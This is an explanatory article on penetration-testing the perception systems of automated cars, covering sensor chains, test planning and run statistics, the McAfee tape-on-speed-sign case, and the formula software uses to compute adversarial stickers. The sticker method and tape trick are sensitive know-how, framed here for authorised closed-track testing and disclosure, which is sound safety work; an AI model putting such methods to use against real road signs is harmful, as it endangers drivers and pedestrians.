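# Penetration testing of automated vehicles with physical and adversarial manipulations of what they see

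## How an automated car sees, and what a penetration test of it is

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to make a system fail the way an attacker or a hostile environment might, so that its makers can fix the weakness. The practice comes from computer security, where testers break into networks. An automated vehicle is any car that uses its own sensors to steer, brake or accelerate, whether or not a driver must supervise it. A tester can make one fail without touching its computers. Tape on a traffic sign, mud on a windscreen, a lamp aimed at a camera or a disguised obstacle may be enough. Testers set up these conditions on closed ground and record whether the car misreads the road and what it then does.

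These tests target the perception system, meaning the sensors and software that turn light and radio echoes into a description of lanes, signs and objects. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, treats attacks on this system as a security matter. Its *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) includes altered road signs and blinded cameras among the risks that carmakers should guard against, according to Popular Science's *US government updates cybersecurity recommendations for vehicles*.

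### From a stop sign to the brakes

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign in daylight. Sunlight reflects off the sign and travels tens of metres through the air to a camera behind the windscreen. The camera emits no light of its own. A Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study for NHTSA, *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), sorts the problems that can affect this light by where they arise: at the object itself, in the air, in a film on the sensor's surface, in the sensor and its mounting, or from stray light elsewhere. The first two can occur before the light reaches the car. For example, someone can put a sticker on the sign, or fog can scatter the light.

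Dried mud on the windscreen blocks part of the light, and a scratch bends it. The lens then forms an image, and the software relies on the lens pointing in a known direction. If a workshop replaces the windscreen and leaves the camera slightly crooked, the sign appears in the wrong part of the image and the car miscalculates the sign's position. The image sensor turns the light into a set of numbers for each pixel, and each number has a maximum value. A low sun shining directly into the camera can push pixels to that maximum, and later software cannot recover a sign that the sensor never recorded. Next, image processing sets the exposure, balances the colours and removes noise. A bright lamp beside the sign can make this stage darken the whole image, including the sign.

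The picture now goes to a detector, usually a neural network, which is a program that learns its behaviour from many labelled example images instead of following written rules. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on perception, describes the detector's output as a set of boxes drawn on the image, each with a label and a confidence score. For the stop sign, this might be a box, the label "stop sign" and a score of 0.94. Software commonly drops detections below some minimum score. A pattern stuck on the sign can therefore make the system miss it by lowering the score below that minimum, without making the sign resemble anything else. Testers call this a hiding attack. An appearing attack makes the system report a sign or object that is not there.

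A camera delivers many frames a second, and a tracker links the detections in successive frames into one object with a position and a history. If a branch briefly hides a sign, the tracker can keep a record of the sign until the camera detects it again. Tracking can also prolong an error. In *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) class an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames as at best intermittent, but note that tracking can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one.

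Next, in sensor fusion, the car combines the camera's detections with data from radar, lidar or a stored map before it decides what is there. A physical change can affect this step through a sensor other than the camera. For instance, filler in a repaired bumper can weaken the signal of the radar behind it. Planning software then chooses a path and a speed. The plan can be wrong even when perception is correct, for example when wind has turned a genuine stop sign to face the wrong road. Finally, the car sends a command to the brakes. Wet leaves under the tyres lengthen the stopping distance, so a detection that would have been just in time on dry asphalt comes too late.

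Khan and colleagues point out that each module in this chain depends on the one before it being right, so an early error can reach the brakes. An early error can also have no effect on what the car does. If the detector misses the sign at 60 metres and finds it at 40, the car may still stop smoothly. As Zhang and colleagues write, "Component-level success does not guarantee system-level harm." A component-level result is a finding that one model erred on some images, while a system-level result is a finding about what the whole car displayed or did. Stowe and colleagues make the same distinction for ordinary wear, since a sensor's performance does not translate directly into the performance of the braking or steering feature that uses it. Much of the published evidence is component-level, and a reader who takes it for evidence about whole cars will usually overestimate the danger.

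The chain is also somewhat idealised. Zhang and colleagues leave out "end-to-end" designs, in which one large network works from camera images towards driving commands with few separate stages. A tester of such a car may find no intermediate output such as "stop sign, 0.94", and can then observe only the car's behaviour.

### What radar and lidar measure that a camera does not

A single camera has to infer distance from its image, but radar measures it by sending out radio waves and timing the echo. The shift in the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect) gives the speed at which the object approaches or recedes. Radar also works in the dark and performs well in fog and rain. Stowe and colleagues note that a signal at 24 or 76.5 gigahertz passes easily through a plastic cover that would make a camera useless. But radar's picture is coarse. Lidar works similarly, using pulses of infrared laser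 light, and builds a much more detailed three-dimensional cloud of points. It also works in the dark, but heavy rain or fog weakens it, and raindrops can return echoes of their own.

These sensors help much more with some errors than with others. In the notation of Khan and colleagues, a camera detection has a box, a label and a score, while a lidar detection has only a box and a score. Lidar can confirm that a flat plate stands on a pole beside the road, but it is poorly suited to confirming that the plate reads "stop", because the word is painted on. In cars that carry a map, the map could supply that information if it records the sign. The extra sensors help more with an obstacle in the lane, because a solid object reflects laser pulses whatever is painted on it.

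How much protection fusion gives also depends on the stage at which it happens. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data before any objects are detected. Late fusion produces a separate list of objects from each sensor and then matches the lists, for example by checking whether a lidar box, projected onto the image, overlaps a camera box by enough. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that early fusion lets a disturbance in one sensor spread into the shared description, while separate lists are easier to check against each other. Khan and colleagues describe how an attacker can still exploit late fusion by deceiving two sensors separately so that both give the same false result.

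Automated cars differ widely in the sensors they carry. According to Gupta and Passerone, recent Teslas have 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar, while Waymo's sixth-generation driverless system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. Showing that a trick works on one of these cars is therefore only weak evidence that it would work on the other.

### Why a change that a person would ignore can mislead a network

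People recognise a stop sign by its shape, its colour, the word on it and its position at a junction. A neural network starts without this knowledge and learns from labelled images. During training, a program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The network can learn to use any pattern in the pixels that separates stop signs from everything else, including faint textures and combinations of edges that drivers don't notice. These patterns can work very well on ordinary photographs, so a high score on such photographs doesn't show whether the network relies on them.

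If the sign is changed in a way that disrupts those cues but leaves its shape and wording alone, the network's score drops sharply, even though a driver still reads "stop". NIST (2025), the American standards institute, suggests in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that this may happen because models use features "not aligned with human perception". This is a good working explanation, though NIST does not present it as settled.

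Random changes rarely have the right effect, so testers usually compute the change they need. If they have access to the network, software can calculate how a slight alteration of each pixel would move the score, alter every pixel a little in the harmful direction, and repeat. Each alteration may be trivial, but the score depends on thousands of pixels, so the effects add up. Researchers call the result an adversarial example, an input close to the original that gets a different answer. Making one for a road is much harder than making one on a screen, because the change must still work after printing, at different distances and viewing angles, in different light, and within the limits of the camera. NIST adds that detectors are harder to fool than programs that label a whole picture, because the attacker has to defeat many candidate boxes of different sizes. Researchers have nonetheless fooled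 detectors with stickers on road signs.

### Who is supervising

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels. Level 0 has no sustained automation. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed and a Level 2 feature controls both, with the driver supervising throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its limits, but a person must be ready to take over on request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop without anyone's help, and Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive. The level describes the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. Automatic emergency braking falls outside Levels 1 to 5 because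 it acts only for a moment, but it is still commonly called driver assistance, as are lane centring and other automation that a driver must supervise.

If a Level 2 car misses the stop sign, the driver should see it and brake, so a collision requires that the driver fail as well. Several manufacturers told Stowe and colleagues that the driver is responsible for safe operation, and that the car would switch a feature off if a health check showed degraded performance. A driverless car has nobody on board to correct the error, so the system itself must cope with it or recognise that something is wrong. Supervision is a weaker safeguard when the car detects something that isn't there. If it brakes hard for a nonexistent pedestrian, the manoeuvre may be half over before the driver can override it, and the driver behind has even less warning.

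The meaning of a test result also depends on the system's operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and light for which its makers designed it. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. If the lines are obscured for a short stretch, the feature relies on a map, other sensors or the car ahead. If they stay obscured for longer, it prompts the person to take over. A tester who covers lane lines in front of such a car should therefore accept either safe driving or a timely handover as a good outcome. The bad outcome is that the car keeps driving in the wrong place without detecting a problem. Whether a car detects that it has left its domain is also a central question in crashes in fog and glare.

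### Validation, robustness testing and penetration testing

People often use the terms validation, robustness testing and penetration testing loosely, but the three activities have different purposes. Ordinary validation checks whether the car works in the conditions its makers expect, so engineers drive past clean signs with a clean camera and count successes. Robustness testing measures how far performance falls when conditions are bad. Stowe and colleagues, for example, prepared scratches, sealant and other degradations at three levels of severity and compared the sensors' data with and without them. A penetration test is meant to find out whether someone can make the car fail, so the tester picks a condition for its effect and may search a long time for it.

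Because the two kinds of test select their conditions differently, their failure rates mean different things. If a robustness test dirties cameras with mud like that which cars collect in winter, its failure rate gives some indication of how often drivers will meet the problem. In a penetration test, a single failure that the tester can repeat is already a finding, but the failure rate doesn't indicate how often drivers will meet the problem, because the tester looked for the worst case.

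Degradation is a loss of image or signal quality, whether natural or deliberate. Adversarial manipulation is a change to the scene or sensor that someone chose because it makes the perception system err. Degradation typically removes information, so a person looking through the same dirty glass would struggle too, whereas a computed sticker makes the network misread a sign that people can still read. Mud and glare belong to both kinds of test, because either a passing lorry or a vandal can throw mud at a camera, and a dazzling light can be the evening sun or a lamp that somebody aimed. Gupta and Passerone treat rain, fog and poor light as conditions that strengthen or mask an attack, not as attacks themselves. That is sensible for weather, which nobody controls, but it would be a poor rule for dirt and lamps, which an attacker can control.

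Attackers in other fields also seem to prefer crude methods. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the pictures rather than using optimisation. Web fraud is very different from road traffic, but a penetration test of a car that tried only computed patterns would miss the simplest attack, a smear of dirt.

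Testers also differ in how much they know about the system. In NIST's terms, a white-box test assumes full knowledge of the model, including its design and training data, and shows how the system performs against the worst possible adversary. A black-box tester knows little or nothing about the model and can only present inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box testing covers everything in between. A manufacturer can run white-box tests on its own cars, but an outside laboratory testing a showroom car generally cannot.

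Black-box methods for image classifiers often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries are easy to make when each is a file sent to a server, but on a test track each may require another approach to the sign, with a person resetting the scene in between. Outside testers therefore often rely on black-box transfer, designing the manipulation on a model they can inspect and then trying it on the car. Transfer works because networks trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. How well it works depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the stand-in model is. A failed transfer may mean that the car is robust or that the stand-in was a poor match.

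## Planning a test, from permission to the number of runs

When a sticker fails to fool a car, that run alone rarely shows whether the car is robust or the sticker was poor. To find out, the tester needs to plan other runs in advance, such as runs past an untouched sign, runs with other stickers, and enough repeats to rule out luck.

Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, use a definition of testing that can serve as a checklist. The tester makes a statement about a system, expresses it as a number, specifies the conditions, and compares the outcome with knowledge of the ideal result. In 2021 they found no common method for testing perception this way in the real world. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating organisation, now has detailed track rules for whole cars in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions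 Protocol* (2026), which it uses to score new cars on avoiding collisions. A penetration tester can borrow much of that track procedure, but has to specify the attacker, the manipulations and usually the number of runs.

### The function and the unsafe outcome

"Does mud confuse the car?" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify a function or an unsafe outcome. Suppose a taxi company wants to know whether its cars' automatic emergency braking still works after someone has interfered with what the camera sees. The function under test is braking for a stationary car ahead, and the unsafe outcome is hitting that car when an unaltered taxi travelling at the same speed would have stopped in time. If the taxi can't stop from 80 km/h with clean glass either, a collision at 80 km/h with muddy glass doesn't show that the mud had any effect.

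Some outcomes fall between stopping and hitting. When Stowe and colleagues drove a car with degraded sensors, it sometimes switched a feature off, sometimes performed worse and sometimes behaved as usual. The taxi company should decide in advance how to score a run in which the dashboard reports a blocked camera and the braking function turns itself off. It makes sense to give this outcome its own category, rather than count it as a pass or an ordinary failure, so that the results show both the loss of the function and the warning to the driver.

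Testers also need a rule for when to score each run. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests of four production cars, which displayed a new speed limit only when the body of the car was about halfway past the sign. A tester who ended the run just before the sign would have recorded a failure that hadn't happened. The researchers therefore based their scoring on when the driver needed the information. A stop sign had to appear on the display before the car reached the sign, and a speed limit had to appear as the car passed it.

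Euro NCAP fixes its criteria before testing by having the manufacturer predict a result for each combination of speed and layout, in colour bands that correspond to impact speeds. The laboratory checks a selection of these predictions, with a tolerance of 2 km/h. An attacker makes no such predictions, but the tester can write down equivalent criteria before the test. For the taxi, any contact with the target is a failure, and the tester records the impact speed to show how severe it was.

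The plan should also include criteria for voiding a run. Euro NCAP accepts a braking run only if the car's speed stays between the target and 1 km/h above it and, on a straight approach, the car stays within 5 centimetres of its intended path until the system intervenes. Those limits suit a steering robot, and a human driver will need wider ones. The tester should set the limits before testing begins, because it is tempting to find fault with a run that produced an unwelcome result.

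### Describing the attacker or the natural cause

The next step is to describe who or what interferes with the car, starting with access. A person at the roadside can alter a sign, repaint a lane line or leave an object in the road, and every passing car will encounter the change. A person who can touch the car for a minute in a car park can smear the glass in front of the camera, but this affects only that car. A lamp or projector works from a distance and leaves nothing behind, although its user generally has to be nearby when the car passes.

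*On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey of 53 papers, shows how varied these routes are. In one attack, a drone held a board in the air to hide a car from lidar. In another, researchers stuck a translucent film with coloured spots on a camera lens. The survey also lists goals other than a crash. An attacker may instead want the car to break a traffic rule, or to stop indefinitely in front of an obstacle that it wrongly classifies as blocking the road. A test that counts only collisions would record the stopped car as a pass.

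The next choice is how much the attacker knows about the system. Two thirds of the attacks in that 2022 survey assumed complete knowledge, and only 9% assumed none. The balance was already shifting then, but the older literature mostly describes attackers who know far more than a vandal would. The taxi company would naturally start with an attacker who has no inside knowledge.

The resources a test needs are harder to estimate, and *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* is among the few papers that tried to measure them. In 2023, Hamon and Junklewitz, at the European Commission's research centre, used a published paper and its public code to rebuild GRAPHITE, a program that computes stickers for traffic signs. A sticker's score was the share of simulated viewing conditions in which it fooled the sign classifier. The original program averaged 78%. Their version reached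 75% under the same conditions, but 55% under a different set of simulated conditions.

A separate experiment started from a sticker score of 70% and added the errors that a real attacker would face. A change of perspective alone cut the score to 23%. Combining that change with a slightly rotated sticker, shifted colours and a brighter, more saturated image cut it to 7%. In a later laboratory test with stickers printed on office paper and placed on a real stop sign, a small change in the camera's angle could determine whether the attack worked.

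They concluded that such attacks were not easily possible on real roads without a large investment of resources and knowledge. This is good evidence about one program and one small classifier, but weaker evidence about attackers today, because much of the effort was programming, which now takes less work, and because other researchers have since misled a production car with printed stickers. Their more lasting point is that an analyst should ask whether the attacker could get the same result with less effort. If covering the sign with plain cardboard has the same effect, few attackers will bother to compute a pattern.

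For a natural cause, the tester considers frequency and severity instead of an attacker's knowledge and cost. The tester needs to know roughly how thick the dirt on the company's taxis gets in February and how often it gets that thick. Otherwise, the amount of dirt put on the glass for a "severe" level is arbitrary.

### Choosing the manipulations

The attacker description usually leaves far more candidate tests than anyone can run. Stowe, Beale and colleagues offer a way to cut the list in *A Method for the Characterization of Perception Sensors*. They put the sensors, manoeuvres and conditions into a table and judge which combinations are likely to matter. They first test two to four levels of each factor, then add levels wherever the response bends sharply or one factor changes the effect of another.

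This second round is needed because degradation often has a non-linear effect. A light film of dirt may do nothing, a slightly thicker one may halve the camera's range, and a heavier one may make little further difference. A tester who tried only "clean" and "filthy" would know that dirt matters but not how much of it causes a problem. Rain and distance can also interact, so rain that hardly affects a target at 20 metres may hide one at 100.

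Since the simplest attack may be a smear of dirt, the final list should keep at least one crude manipulation for every sophisticated one.

### Where to run the test

A tester can alter images in a simulator, test a single sensor on a bench, drive a small model car, or drive a full-size car on a track. These settings differ greatly in price, and each leaves out something that another includes.

Simulation allows by far the most runs. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2025) describes a program that intercepts each frame from a simulated camera, adds fog, blur, glare or drifting raindrops, and passes the altered frame to the driving software. It can process stored images one at a time or run a closed-loop test, in which the car's reaction changes the next frames. To set the severity, the researchers increased each effect until a person could no longer reliably interpret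 the scene, set the maximum just below that point and divided the range into five levels. They ranked the effects by running 49 of them at all five levels on ten roads, a total of 2,450 scenarios. The program also stores the random seeds so a tester can replay a failure.

The simulation program changes the picture after the simulated camera has taken it, so it doesn't reproduce light scattering inside a real lens or exposure control darkening the scene in response to a lamp. Severities set by eye also have no physical unit, so a tester can't reproduce "fog, level 3" on a track. The driving software in the simulator is usually a research model, because carmakers seldom share their own. A simulation can therefore help identify which conditions deserve a closer look and show how an error in one frame spreads through the next hundred, but it can't show that a particular production car is safe.

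Hoss and colleagues say real tests remain necessary because sensor hardware interacts with its surroundings in complex ways that are hard to imitate. A bench test captures part of that interaction. The tester fixes a camera, lidar or radar in place, points it at a known target and puts a degraded sample between them. Stowe and colleagues prepared sandblasted, tinted and sealant-smeared acrylic for the optical sensors, and plastic panels with filler or epoxy for radar. Because nothing else moves, any change in the signal comes from the sample, and the tester can measure how much light the sample blocks.

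Bench tests leave out the effects of the road, which can be large. When Stowe, Beale and colleagues mounted sensors on a moving vehicle, a camera with a specified range of 250 metres tracked the target car to only 133 metres in dry conditions and 116 metres in simulated rain. A lidar with a specified range of 600 metres tracked it to only 145 metres. Some radars matched their specifications. Even these road figures may overstate the sensors' performance, since the researchers used satellite positioning to locate the target in their analysis, while a perception system has to find it unaided.

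Weather is hard to reproduce artificially. The National Physical Laboratory's *Performance Testing for Sensors in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a British feasibility study, called it the largest gap in existing test facilities. The study found no site that could control the size or distribution of raindrops. Facilities may have improved since, but a tester who uses sprinklers should measure and describe the rainfall they produce, because simulated rain may differ considerably between sites.

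Model-car tests fall between bench tests and track tests. A shoebox-sized car with a real camera drives on a printed road, so its movements change what the camera sees next, and it can crash repeatedly without hurting anyone. Testers can use it to check cheaply whether a manipulation survives printing, real light and a moving viewpoint. However, its camera sits a few centimetres above the ground, it stops almost at once, and it generally runs a small network trained only on a toy road. A failure therefore shows that the mechanism is physically possible, but the failure rate has almost no bearing on a full-sized car.

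Only a track test of the full car can show what that car will do. Such tests were rare in the 2022 survey. About a quarter of its papers evaluated a whole driving system, even counting simulation, and the share was 7% for attacks on camera-based object detection. A research vehicle with full automation costs about $250,000, according to the survey. Driver assistance is much cheaper to test. The team that tested the four production cars borrowed or rented them.

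Speed is a less obvious weakness of track tests. That team worked in a car park with a 5 mph limit and started about 50 metres from the sign, which gave the car some 22 seconds to detect it. At 50 km/h, a car covers the same distance in under four seconds. The slower car captures many more frames, so it has many more chances to detect the sign at least once. A slow test may therefore underestimate a hiding attack and overestimate an appearing attack, because the car also has more time to detect a false sign.

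The settings work best in sequence. Stowe and colleagues began with static samples, then tried the most damaging ones on sensors on a moving vehicle, and finally tested a complete car. A penetration tester can follow the same order, starting with simulation if suitable software is available. The tester can use early results to choose what to test next, but shouldn't present them in the final report as findings about the car.

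### Permission, safety and disclosure

Before testing begins, the tester needs written permission from the owners of the land and the car. A rental agreement that allows someone to drive a car doesn't obviously allow them to cover its camera with mud or drive the car at an obstacle. The permission should mention possible damage, the data the tester will record and the condition in which the car will be returned. The car's condition matters for safety because a trace of film on the windscreen or a misaligned camera could affect the next driver, who won't know that a test took place.

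The test has to take place on ground closed to the public. Putting a sticker on a public stop sign is illegal in many places and dangerous everywhere, whatever the purpose. The production-car team used the empty roof of a parking structure and made sure nobody could see the altered signs from a public road. Lamps and lasers need a stricter version of this precaution, because a beam that misses the camera continues to whatever is behind it.

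If a test may end in a collision, the obstacle must be soft. Euro NCAP uses dummy cars, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists that follow the ISO 19206 standards, which specify targets that look realistic to the sensors. Before a test series, Euro NCAP permits up to ten runs at the lowest speed at which the system should work, to check that the system functions. It is sensible to start a penetration test slowly too, and to increase the speed only after the car and crew have behaved as expected.

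A safety driver stays in the car but can easily spoil the result. Pressing a pedal may override the function under test, and a nervous driver will brake before the car has had time to respond. The plan should therefore set an abort point, a place on the track beyond which the driver or a robot brakes whatever the car is doing. In some motorcycle tests, Euro NCAP lets the laboratory program a robot to brake at the last position from which full braking still keeps the car out of the motorcycle's path. A run that ends this way still counts as a failure of the car's own braking. It has no impact speed, and the laboratory should record why.

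Finally, before finding any failures, the tester should agree on how to report them to the maker. The production-car team privately reported its findings to the manufacturers of all four cars, including the cars that the stickers had not fooled. As agreed with the companies, the team's paper called the cars C1 to C4 and listed five models from which the four had come. A useful private report includes the software version, the test conditions, the raw recordings and enough detail for the maker to repeat the failure. The public version can describe the mechanism and give the failure rate without including a pattern that a reader could print.

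### Controls

The most important control is the unaltered scene. If the car misses a clean stop sign one time in five, and misses the sign with a sticker on it just as often, the sticker has had no measurable effect. Testers should repeat these baseline runs throughout the day, because the car may perform differently at four o'clock, when the sun is lower and the windscreen has collected insects, than it did at one.

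A second control is a harmless version of the manipulation. For a computed sticker, this is a plain sticker of the same size in the same place. If both make the car miss the sign, covering part of the sign is enough to cause the failure and the pattern is irrelevant. Training the network against computed patterns won't fix that failure. Similarly, a clear film on the glass controls for the film that carries the dirt, and a switched-off lamp controls for the stand in the road.

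An empty pole makes a good third control for sign tests. Three of the four production cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after the researchers had hidden it, and cleared it only when they drove past its position. If a tester turns back before that point, the next run may begin with the last run's sign still in memory. Completing every pass reduces this risk, and an occasional run with the empty pole will show whether a sign has carried over anyway.

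A test plan should limit the light conditions and include measurements of them. Euro NCAP requires more than 2,000 lux in daylight, no strong shadows across the test area, and no driving towards or away from the sun in direct sunlight. It also has laboratories record the light, temperature and wind at least every half hour, and preferably before every run. The production-car team used a much narrower range of 25,000 to 30,000 lux, on sunny afternoons between one and four. A narrow range makes runs easier to compare, but the results then apply only to bright afternoons. In a test of glare, the sun is the manipulation, so the tester has to relax the rule about its direction and record its angle instead.

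The tester should note the car's software version every morning, because many cars update overnight and a new version is in effect a different car. The tester should also record exact positions, because another laboratory couldn't rebuild a scene from the words "oncoming headlights" alone. Euro NCAP measures the location of car and target to 3 centimetres and their speed to 0.1 km/h, a hundred times a second. In its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), one test of headlamp glare places a stopped car with dipped headlights in the middle of the adjacent lane, 1.5 to 2.5 metres beyond the path of a pedestrian dummy.

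Clean and altered runs should be mixed in a random order, set by a list of random numbers drawn up before the first run. If all the clean runs come first and all the altered ones last, the tester can't separate the effect of the sticker from that of the time of day. Changing signs by hand between runs is slow, so a reasonable compromise is to do two or three runs with each sign, then shuffle the order of the signs and repeat. Where possible, the person who scores the video shouldn't know which condition it shows.

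### How many runs

Suppose the car has a fixed probability p of failing in a given condition, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n runs are free of failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that result would have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all without a failure | Upper bound on the true failure rate |
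|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Three runs without a failure are compatible with a car that fails more often than it succeeds. For longer series without failures, dividing three by the number of runs gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate. A single failure raises that bound considerably. One failure in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%.

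The same arithmetic applies to successful attacks. If a manipulation succeeds in three runs out of three, its true success rate is at least 37% at the same level of confidence. A results table would show 100%, but even 37% is enough to count as a vulnerability. Establishing a weakness therefore takes far fewer runs than ruling one out.

The production-car team made three runs per condition and argued that it could not calculate statistical significance for any single condition, because all three runs always agreed and the variance was zero. This is true of tests that divide by the standard deviation, but the bound above doesn't use the variance and can be calculated even when all three results are identical. The team also thought that a few more attempts would be unlikely to change the results, which may be right, but three runs are too few to show it.

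Comparing a manipulation with its baseline takes a slightly different calculation. Suppose the car passes three clean runs and fails three altered ones, with the six runs done in random order. If the alteration had no effect and three of the runs were going to fail anyway, the chance that those three would be exactly the altered runs is one in 20. With five runs of each kind and five failures, the chance is one in 252. A tester who tries many patterns will eventually see such a split by chance, so any apparent effect should be checked with a fresh set of runs.

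Retests can also make a car look more reliable than it is. When a car misses its predicted result in a test without added difficulties, Euro NCAP allows two additional runs, and the car passes if it succeeds in both. Under this rule, a car that fails 30% of its runs would still pass the test about 85% of the time. That may be acceptable in a rating scheme that covers many test points, but in a penetration test it would discard real findings, so the first failure should still be counted.

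All these figures assume independent runs, but runs repeated in one afternoon are not independent because they share the same sunlight, sticker placement, tyre temperature and dirt on the windscreen. If the sticker is slightly crooked, it is crooked in all thirty runs, so the tester has measured the effect of only that placement.

Statisticians often allow for this with a correlation between runs on the same day, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (every run a copy of the first). With m runs a day and a correlation of r, the effective number of independent runs is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. At a modest correlation of 0.2, thirty runs in one afternoon count as only four to five independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean series rises from 9.5% to roughly 49%. Five runs on each of six afternoons are equivalent to nearly 17 independent runs, which gives a bound of about 16%. The value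 of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the real one can't be estimated from a series without failures. Whatever the real value, it makes sense to spread the runs over several days and to remove and replace the manipulation between them.

Time limits the number of runs. The production-car team needed more than two hours per car for three runs at each of 14 signs, or about three minutes a run. It estimated that thirty runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely, but at its actual pace they would take closer to twenty. The team treated this as a reason to stop at three. A randomised plan over several days avoids much of the difficulty, because changes in the light then affect all the signs alike.

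### A worked test matrix

The taxi company can now write its plan. The car approaches a soft, stationary dummy car at 20 or 40 km/h, and any contact is a failure. Testing both speeds is worth the expense because speed can change the result. In *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), a study by the American motoring association AAA, collisions in simulated rain rose from 17% of runs at 25 mph to 33% at 35 mph.

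The assumed attacker has no inside knowledge and little money. The company chooses a mud film in front of the camera, a lamp facing the car and a patterned cover on the dummy, each at three severities measured on a bench. The harmless versions are a clear film, the same lamp switched off and a plain cover of the same size.

| Condition | Versions | Speeds | Repeats | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing altered | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
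| Harmless versions | 3 | 2 | 10 | 60 |
| Mud film | 3 | 2 | 10 | 60 |
| Lamp | 3 | 2 | 10 | 60 |
| Patterned cover | 3 | 2 | 10 | 60 |
| Follow-up of the two most worrying combinations | 2 | as found | 20 | 40 |
| Total | | | | 300 |

The first five rows contain 26 combinations of condition and speed. The crew runs each combination twice a day for five days, in a new random order each day. Allowing five minutes per run, including time to rebuild the dummy after a collision, the 52 daily runs take a little over four hours. The follow-up takes place on later days, and only its runs count towards the failure rates of the two chosen combinations. The company chose them because their first ten runs looked bad, so those runs probably exaggerate the problem.

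After ten clean runs in one combination, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, or about 30% with the correlation of 0.2 between runs on the same day. If all 60 runs with the mud film are clean and independent, the average failure rate over its three severities and two speeds is below 5%, although the vehicle could still fail much more often with the heaviest film at 40 km/h. To show a rate below 1% for that combination, the company would need 299 clean runs, almost as many as the 300 in the entire plan.

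## Altering traffic signs with tape, stickers and printed posters

In February 2020 the security company McAfee published the best-known test in this field. A piece of tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign caused two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, to read the sign as 85 mph. Both cars used an older camera system from Mobileye, whose cameras were then in more than 40 million vehicles.

The researchers began in a laboratory with a webcam and an image classifier, and computed sets of stickers that made the classifier read a stop sign as an "added lane" sign and a 35 mph limit as 45. It still read the sign correctly when they covered part of it or placed the stickers at random. When they showed a sign with the computed stickers to the cars, the head-up display gave the wrong limit almost at once. They then removed stickers to see when the effect would disappear, but a single two-inch strip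 of black tape on one digit was still enough to cause it.

The tape made the 3 look more like an 8, a mistake a person might also make at a glance, and the testers needed no optimisation to find it. The cars were also easier to fool than the webcam classifier, which had needed four stickers in particular places. Other testers can use the same method by removing parts of a working computed sticker until it stops working. If a plain strip of tape still works, the maker has a much simpler weakness to fix than the computed pattern suggested.

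The misreading could also affect the car's speed. On these Teslas, a driver could double-tap the cruise control lever to set the speed to the last limit the camera had read. In McAfee's test, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, but the driver braked well before it got there. The 50 mph increase described in MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) is the difference between the two limits rather than the car's actual increase in speed. The trick seemed to work only with the first version of the feature.

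McAfee had told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in the autumn of 2019. By its account, both companies welcomed the research but neither planned to change the cameras already on the road, and Mobileye replied that its newer versions handled such signs. McAfee tried a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera and couldn't reproduce the error, though it called this testing "very limited". By then the newest Teslas no longer used Mobileye and didn't appear to read signs at all. The 85 mph reading therefore applies to one old generation of camera and is weak evidence about cars on sale today.

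### How software computes a sticker

Tape works when one sign already resembles another. Where there is no such resemblance, testers have software search for a pattern. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, set out the search in a form that, with small changes, covers much of the published work. The software looks for the pattern δ that makes this total as small as possible:

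(1/N) · Σ f( Tᵢ( m·δ + (1 − m)·x ) ) + λ₁·C(δ) + g·λ₂·S(δ)

In the expression m·δ + (1 − m)·x, x is a photograph of the sign, δ is the sticker's pattern, and m is a mask, a grid with ones where the sticker goes and zeros everywhere else. The result is the photograph with the sticker pasted on. The mask keeps the change inside a small area, while the software can change that area a great deal. A faint change spread over every pixel works on a screen, but on a road the noise in the camera's image would hide it.

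Each Tᵢ is a random change in viewing conditions. Ji and colleagues rotate the image by up to 15 degrees, resize it by up to 10%, and vary its brightness by up to 20% and its contrast by up to 10%. The function f gives the network's raw score for the correct sign, and the first part of the total averages that score over N altered views, four at each step. A pattern that fools the network from only one angle leaves this average high. Researchers call the technique expectation over transformation, and nearly every printed attack relies on some version of it.

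The penalty C grows when the sticker's colours differ from those of the surrounding sign or are too extreme to print well. The penalty S grows when the texture looks out of place or changes abruptly from one pixel to the next. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much effectiveness the tester will give up for a less noticeable sticker. The factor g stays close to zero until the colours roughly match, because refining the texture does little good while the colour is wrong.

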